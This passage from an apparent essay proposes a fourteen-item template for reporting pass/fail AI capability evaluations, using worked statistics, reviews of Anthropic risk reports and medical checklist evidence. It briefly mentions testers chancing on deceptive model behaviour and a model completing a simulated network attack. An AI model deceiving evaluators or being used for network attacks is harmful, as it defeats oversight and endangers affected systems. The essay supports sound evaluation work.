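"Very unlikely" expresses a belief, so it combines prior odds with evidence. Separating the arguments helps, because experience with earlier models acts much like a prior and the tests supply new evidence. But readers with different prior odds also need to know how strong the test evidence is on its own. If clean results were five times as likely from a safe model as from a misaligned one, someone who began with a 10% probability of misalignment should lower it to about 2%, and someone who began with 40%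 should lower it only to about 12%. "Very unlikely" might describe a 2% probability, but hardly 12%.

Outside reviewers can check whether the argument in such a case is sound. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined an argument in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report that the company's models posed very little catastrophic risk by automating research and development. METR concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim and found significant problems with its analytical rigour. This criticism of the argument is not a finding that the risk was high.

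Reviewers who see only a finished report can't count the runs it leaves out. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, based their assessment of the August report solely on Anthropic's internal version of it. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication or removed passages. The reviewers report that it removed nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions. But if a developer blocked a review, readers of published reviews would not know about it, and this would be selective reporting of reviews rather than of runs.

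According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), the company has since begun to give a team from METR employee-like access, and METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Evaluators with such access could check the logs to see whether a published "3 of 10" left out other runs. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that these evaluators should verify or falsify specific safety claims by the developer and report publicly. For this to work, developers must make claims that a test result could contradict, such as "The success rate on this task is below 10%." A claim like "the model poses little risk" needs further definition before anyone can test it.

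### What the rules leave out

STREAM and the International Network's document are the two most detailed sets of rules, and they have the same gaps.

| Item | STREAM | International Network |
|---|---|---|
| Number of items and runs | Yes | Yes |
| Measure of uncertainty | Yes | Yes |
| Results that would rule a capability in or out | Yes, as ranges of scores | No |
| Preregistration | Report states whether conclusions had preregistered falsification conditions | Recommended in the glossary |
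| Measure of evidence, such as a likelihood ratio or Bayes factor | No | No |
| Rule for when to stop testing | No | No |
| Threshold success rate | No | No |

Omitting a measure of evidence does the least harm, because readers can calculate one from pass/fail counts. Requiring a Bayes factor could make reports worse, since a developer could publish only the figure from a favourable prior. The case for requiring a measure is stronger when the results are graded scores, as in many uplift trials, because readers can't calculate one from averages alone and few developers publish every participant's score.

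Without a stopping rule, readers can't tell whether the evaluator planned the published number of runs or arrived at it along the way. The number can change innocently when evaluators follow the network's debugging advice, which is to begin with small trial runs, look for faults and consider repeating the affected parts. This is good practice, but an evaluator may look harder for a fault in a run that unexpectedly succeeded than in one that failed.

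Suppose an evaluator needs 29 failures and no successes to claim a success rate below 10%, but may discard one success as a configuration error and rerun the trial. A model with a true rate of 10% would then pass 18% of the time, instead of 4.7% without the replacement. The network's advice to document problems and label debugging runs makes the replacement visible in the logs, but labeling prevents this increase only if the evaluator labels runs before seeing their outcomes.

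The missing threshold rate is the most serious of the three gaps because it undermines other requirements. To do the power analysis that the network recommends, an evaluator must choose a success rate that the test should be able to detect. But nothing obliges the evaluator to publish that rate or explain why it matters for the harm in question, so readers of the final report see how many items the test used but not why.

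Both sets of rules also offer the least guidance on the evaluations with the fewest trials. STREAM's first version covers benchmarks and gives only preliminary advice on uplift trials. The network excludes uplift trials, expert assessments, red-teaming and tests of agents from its rules, although it notes that many of its practices apply to agents too. Developers therefore have detailed instructions for reporting a benchmark of several hundred questions, but not for reporting ten attacks on a simulated computer network or the opinions of three chemists.

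## A reporting template for presence and absence claims

A developer can follow the existing rules and still publish an absence claim with no threshold rate, stopping rule or measure of evidence. The template below includes all three. It is a new proposal that no organisation has adopted. It covers any pass/fail evaluation, including agent runs and small expert panels.

The template applies the principle, proposed by Patra and Jha, that a statistical result supports a claim only if the method suits the claim and the researchers ran the study as the method assumes. Patra and Jha illustrate this with an invented trial of a reading app in a school district that needs a gain of at least 0.2 standard deviations to justify the cost. Pupils with the app score 0.30 higher, with a 95% interval from 0.02 to 0.58. "The app works (p < 0.05)" is a poor conclusion, because the district needs to know whether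 the gain is at least 0.2. It would be better to report the gain with its interval and state that the trial can't yet show whether the gain is that large.

### The fourteen items

Evaluators complete the items marked with an asterisk before the first run and give a dated copy to someone outside the team.

| Item | What to write | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| **Every claim** | | |
| 1. Claim and threshold rate* | The model version, the task, the threshold and the reason for it | Choosing a threshold that suits the results |
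| 2. Counts by task | Successes and runs for every task and configuration, including discarded runs | Showing only the best or worst result, or counting repeats as independent |
| 3. Stopping rule* | The planned number of runs or the rule for ending, and any departure from it | Stopping when the results look good |
| 4. Elicitation* | Prompts, tools, fine-tuning and token limit, and how the evaluator chose them | Mistaking a lucky configuration for a high success rate |
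| 5. Grader error | How many scores people checked, with false passes and missed successes | Reporting a capability because of one scoring mistake |
| 6. Exact interval | A Clopper-Pearson interval, or a confidence sequence if testing could stop early | Printing "0% ± 0%" after ten failures |
| 7. Measure of evidence* | One measure and its cut-off | Reporting whichever measure looks strongest |
| 8. Conclusion | "Above the threshold", "below the threshold" or "not settled", under the tested conditions | Reading "not significant" as "absent" |
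| **Presence claims** | | |
| 9. Verified transcripts | Who confirmed each success, and how | Counting a success that a configuration error made possible |
| 10. Comparison group | Results without the model, or with an older one | Claiming uplift from a single group |
| 11. Bayes factors or an e-value | Bayes factors under several stated priors, or an e-value with its bet | Hiding how much the result depends on a prior |
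| **Absence claims** | | |
| 12. Upper bound | The one-sided 95% bound on the success rate | Treating no successes as a rate of zero |
| 13. Power* | The chance that the test clears a model with a stated low rate, such as 1% | Running a test too small to support the claim |
| 14. Gaps in elicitation | Methods that an attacker could use and the evaluator didn't | Treating a bound for one set-up as a limit on the model's potential |

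The measure in item 7 determines the conclusion in item 8, and the other figures let readers apply their own standards. If a presence test does not reach its cut-off, the conclusion is "not settled". The evaluator can write "below the threshold" only if an absence test reaches its own cut-off.

"None" is an acceptable entry for any item. An evaluator who had no stopping rule should write "none" so that readers know to distrust the p-value.

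### Both examples under every measure

The next table applies the measures to the two running examples. The exact test uses a one-sided 5% level.

| Measure | Example A: 3 of 10, is θ above 5%? | Example B: 0 of 10, is θ below 10%? |
|---|---|---|
| Clopper-Pearson 95% interval | 7% to 65% | 0% to 31% |
| One-sided 95% bound | At least 9% | At most 26% |
| 95% confidence sequence | 4% to 73% | 0% to 42% |
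| Exact p-value | 0.0115 | 0.35 |
| Mid-p value | 0.0063 | 0.17 |
| Severity of the claim | 0.99 | 0.65 |
| Power of the exact test | 32% if θ is 20% | 0% at every θ |
| Likelihood ratio, rival fixed in advance | 19 (20% against 5%) | 2.6 (1% against 10%) |
| Maximum likelihood ratio | 25.5 | 2.9 |
| Bayes factor against the exact threshold rate | 2.0 to 8.7, depending on the prior | 1.8, with rates from 0% to 10% equally likely |
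| Bayes factor, one range against another | 34 | 3.0 to 19.7 |
| E-process | 8.7 | 2.6 |

In example A, every ratio against a rate of exactly 5% has the same denominator, 0.0105, which is the probability of three successes in ten runs at that rate. The ratios differ because the numerator is the probability of that result under the rival, which is 0.267 at the best-fitting rate of 30%, 0.201 at 20%, 0.091 under the uniform prior and 0.021 under the optimistic one. Dividing these by 0.0105 gives ratios of 25.5, 19, 8.7 and 2.0. The ratio of 34 has a smaller denominator because its null also includes rates below 5%.

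The p-value looks more impressive than most of these ratios because it is calculated without a rival hypothesis. Even the best-fitting rival would produce exactly three successes only about a quarter of the time, which limits how strongly the result can favour it.

The exact test rejects the 5% rate but the e-process doesn't, so an evaluator who could choose between them after seeing the results could decide whether the report rejects that rate.

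Most of the entries in example B come from the p-value, 0.349, which is the probability of ten failures in ten trials if the success rate is 10%. The severity is 1 minus the p-value, and the maximum likelihood ratio is 1 divided by it. Only the Bayes factor of 19.7 looks strong, and it depends on the widest prior.

### Which measure suits which situation

| Situation | Main measure | What it requires |
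|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of runs | Exact p-value and Clopper-Pearson interval | No result would have changed the number of runs |
| Testing may stop early or continue | E-process and confidence sequence | The evaluator chooses the bet before the first run |
| Usable prior information | Bayes factors under several priors | Readers can check where the priors came from |
| Several studies to combine | Pooled counts, or a product of e-values if earlier results prompted later studies | The studies are independent, and pooled studies also tested the same model under the same conditions |

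An e-process is worth using only if the evaluator may need its flexibility. Patra and Jha simulated a school trial of an app in which researchers looked at the results up to 100 times. Stopping at the first p-value below 0.05 gave false positives in 37.6% of studies, compared with 2.2% for an e-process. But when the app had a real effect of 0.2 standard deviations, the e-process had detected it in only 21% of studies by 200 pupils per group, whereas a fixed-sample test of that size would have detected it in 52%. For a trial with a single planned look halfway through, they suggest a compromise, with p-value cut-offs of about 0.005 at that look and 0.048 at the end.

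E-values also let an evaluator change the significance level after seeing the result. With p-values, an evaluator who planned to use the 5% level but announces significance at the 1% level after a striking result loses the p-value's guarantee. Chugg and colleagues explain that e-values still limit the expected loss from decisions made this way.

Prior information is most useful when it comes from models known to have the capability. Suppose earlier tests had shown that such models succeed on the network in example A in 20% to 40% of runs. The Bayes factor for that range is 23.5, and the evaluator would have had a good reason to choose the range before seeing the three successes. Without such tests, the Bayes factor range of 2.0 to 8.7 is a fairer summary.

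When several teams have tested the same model, readers need the counts most. Suppose three teams each see ten failures in ten runs and publish a p-value of 0.35 against the 10% threshold. Fisher's method, a standard way to combine independent p-values, gives 0.39. Pooling the counts gives 30 failures in 30 runs and a p-value of 0.042, which is low enough to support the absence claim. Fisher's method does badly here because it assumes that a p-value can fall anywhere between 0 and 1, but the lowest p-value that ten runs can produce in this test is 0.35.

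Pooling the counts is valid only if the number of teams didn't depend on the results. If the third team ran its test because the first two looked promising, readers can multiply the three e-values instead. The product is 17.4, just short of 20.

Bayes factors from separate evaluations are also hard to combine correctly without the counts. If two evaluations each record 3 successes in 10 runs, each has a Bayes factor of 8.7 under a uniform prior, and the product is 75. Pooling the runs gives 6 successes in 20 and a Bayes factor of 161. The product is lower because the second evaluator started again from the uniform prior and ignored the first evaluator's results. Chugg and colleagues explain that the product matches the combined Bayes factor only if each study starts from the prior as updated by the previous study.

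### The template filled in

Example A uses AISI's counts, task and token limit, but its threshold, stopping rule, choice of prompts and checks are invented. Everything in example B is invented.

| Item | Example A | Example B |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Claim and threshold rate | The model completes this 32-step network attack in more than 5% of runs | The model completes the task in fewer than 10% of runs |
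| 2. Counts by task | 3 of 10 on one network, none discarded | 0 of 10 on one task, none discarded |
| 3. Stopping rule | Ten runs, no early stopping | Ten runs, no early stopping |
| 4. Elicitation | 100 million tokens per run; prompts chosen on other networks | One prompt, standard agent tools, no fine-tuning |
| 5. Grader error | People read all ten logs and found no errors | People read all ten logs and found no errors |
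| 6. Exact interval | 7% to 65% | 0% to 31% |
| 7. Measure of evidence | Exact p-value, cut-off 0.05: 0.0115 | Exact p-value, cut-off 0.05: 0.35 |
| 8. Conclusion | Above 5% on this network | Not settled |
| 9. Verified transcripts | A second reader confirmed all three successes | – |
| 10. Comparison group | Claude Opus 4.6: 0 of 10 (p = 0.11 for the difference) | – |
| 11. Bayes factors or an e-value | 5.9 (sceptical prior), 8.7 (uniform), 2.0 (optimistic) | – |
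| 12. Upper bound | – | 26% |
| 13. Power | – | 0% at every success rate |
| 14. Gaps in elicitation | – | Fine-tuning, other prompts, versions without safety training |

An acceptable conclusion for example A is "The model completed the simulated attack in 3 of 10 runs (95% interval 7% to 65%), which is evidence that its success rate on this network is above 5%." An unacceptable one is "There is a 99% chance that the model can take over corporate networks." The errors in the second are reading a p-value as the probability that the claim is wrong and extending a result from one undefended network to all corporate networks. The entry for the comparison group also rules out claiming that the model is clearly better than its predecessor.

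For example B, an evaluator could write, "The model failed all ten runs, which rules out success rates above 26% with this prompt and these tools but does not show that the rate is below 10%." An unacceptable version would be, "Testing found no sign of the capability, so the model is below the threshold." If the evaluator had filled in the power before testing, they would have seen that ten runs could not support that claim and could have planned at least 29.

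### Do checklists and preregistration improve reporting?

Medical journals have used reporting checklists since the 1990s. The best known is CONSORT, for randomised trials. Turner, Shamseer and colleagues (2012), in *Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting*, summarised 50 evaluations covering 16,604 trials. Journals that endorsed CONSORT published more complete reports than other journals on 25 of 27 measures, although only five of the differences were significant at the 1% level. Trials in endorsing journals were 61% more likely to explain the choice of sample size. None of the evaluations was a randomised experiment, so the endorsing journals may have been better ones anyway. Turner and colleagues still considered the reporting inadequate.

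Reporting checklists seem to work better when they are enforced than when they are only endorsed. In 2013 the Nature journals began requiring a checklist for life-science papers during revision. *Did a change in Nature journals' editorial policy for life sciences research* (2019) counted the animal studies that reported on randomisation, blinding, sample size and excluded animals wherever these applied. The number in Nature journals rose from 0 of 203 before the change to 31 of 181 after it, while similar papers in other journals went from 1 of 164 to 1 of 189. Authors could comply by stating that they had not randomised, which is why the template accepts "none".

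A milder approach failed at the journal PLOS ONE. In *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance*, Hair, Macleod and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned 1,689 manuscripts on animal research. For half of them, the journal asked authors to complete a checklist giving the page where they had reported each item. No paper in either group met the whole checklist, and reporting improved on only one of its 38 parts, animal husbandry. Nobody compared the completed checklists with the papers. The *CONSORT 2025 statement* strongly recommends the same kind of checklist for trials, but the PLOS ONE result suggests it will do little unless editors check it against the paper.

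The most direct test of a template was inconclusive. Struthers, Harwood and colleagues (2025), in *There is no reliable evidence that providing authors with customized article templates*, gave 65 authors an article template with the reporting items built in, and gave another 65 only a recommendation to use the right guideline. Only 37 of the 130 returned a manuscript. Those with the template fully reported 57% of the items, compared with 50% for the others, and the 95% interval for the difference was −5 to 18 percentage points. The result is consistent with both a useful improvement and no improvement. Struthers and colleagues also describe an earlier trial in which a similar writing aid helped students during a supervised session.

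Preregistration may have had a larger effect. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large US-funded trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 reported a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 published later. All the later trials were registered before publication, and none of the earlier ones were. Other things changed around 2000, so the comparison doesn't prove that registration caused the drop. But 12 of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other outcome, which researchers could have presented as the main result without registration.

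An AI developer that fills in the template and checks its own answers would be in much the same position as the PLOS ONE authors. The template is more likely to work if a regulator or outside evaluator checks the entries against the dated plan and the logs.

### Objections to the template

Fourteen items are a lot to report before a release deadline. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that developers write model reports on tight commercial schedules, but argue that a common standard saves time because teams no longer have to decide what to include. This is convincing for the statistics, which software can calculate in seconds, but less so for reading transcripts, checking graders and running comparison groups, which take substantial work.

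A team that can't complete everything should prioritize the threshold rate, the counts, the stopping rule and the elicitation. Outsiders can calculate the interval, the upper bound and the Bayes factors from the counts, but they can't reconstruct those four items. Hair and colleagues likewise suggest concentrating on a few key items. Teams can also do much of the work well before the deadline. *REFORMS* (2024), a 32-item checklist for research that uses machine learning, is meant to be used from the planning stage.

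Precise figures from ten runs can also mislead. The p-value of 0.0115 is exact only if the runs were independent and the scores correct. If one of the three successes in example A were a scoring error, the p-value would rise to 0.086 and the conclusion would change to "not settled". Evaluators should round the figures and state how many scores would have to change to alter the conclusion, which is one in example A. Replacing the numbers with a phrase such as "limited evidence" would make the result's fragility harder to notice without reducing it.

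Developers could game the template by setting a convenient threshold or quietly departing from the plan. Medical researchers often depart from theirs. *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023) pooled results from thousands of studies and estimated that 29% to 37% had a discrepancy between the registered and published main outcome, though some researchers may have disclosed the change. Such changes can favour one kind of result. *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials*, a literature review, cites a study of stroke trials in which negative findings were associated with omitted outcomes and positive findings with added ones. A developer seeking to release a model would have the opposite incentive, to omit the tasks on which the model succeeded.

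Making the plan available to reviewers may not be enough, since one trial that sent peer reviewers information about each study's registration found no effect. *Discrepancy review*, a feasibility study, tried assigning one reviewer to compare the registration with the manuscript, and an outside evaluator could do the same for a safety report. A convenient threshold does less harm if the developer also publishes the counts and the upper bound. A regulator who considers 10% too lenient can then see that ten failures don't rule out 20% either.

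Some entries could help an attacker, particularly task descriptions, prompts and transcripts. As under STREAM, a developer can leave these out of the public report if an independent body has seen them, but the report should list what was withheld so that readers can tell whether it includes harmless items. A presence claim could also attract attackers to the model, so a developer may reasonably delay publishing one until safeguards are working, provided that it sends the completed template to the independent body at once.

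A strict template might discourage evaluators from reporting surprises. A tester who finds deceptive behaviour by chance has no threshold or stopping rule to report, but should still publish the finding, label it exploratory and state how many runs the search covered. A claim about how often the behaviour happens needs new runs. If a tester tries 20 tasks and sees three successes in ten runs on one of them, those runs justify writing a plan for that task, but only runs made under the plan should count towards the claim.
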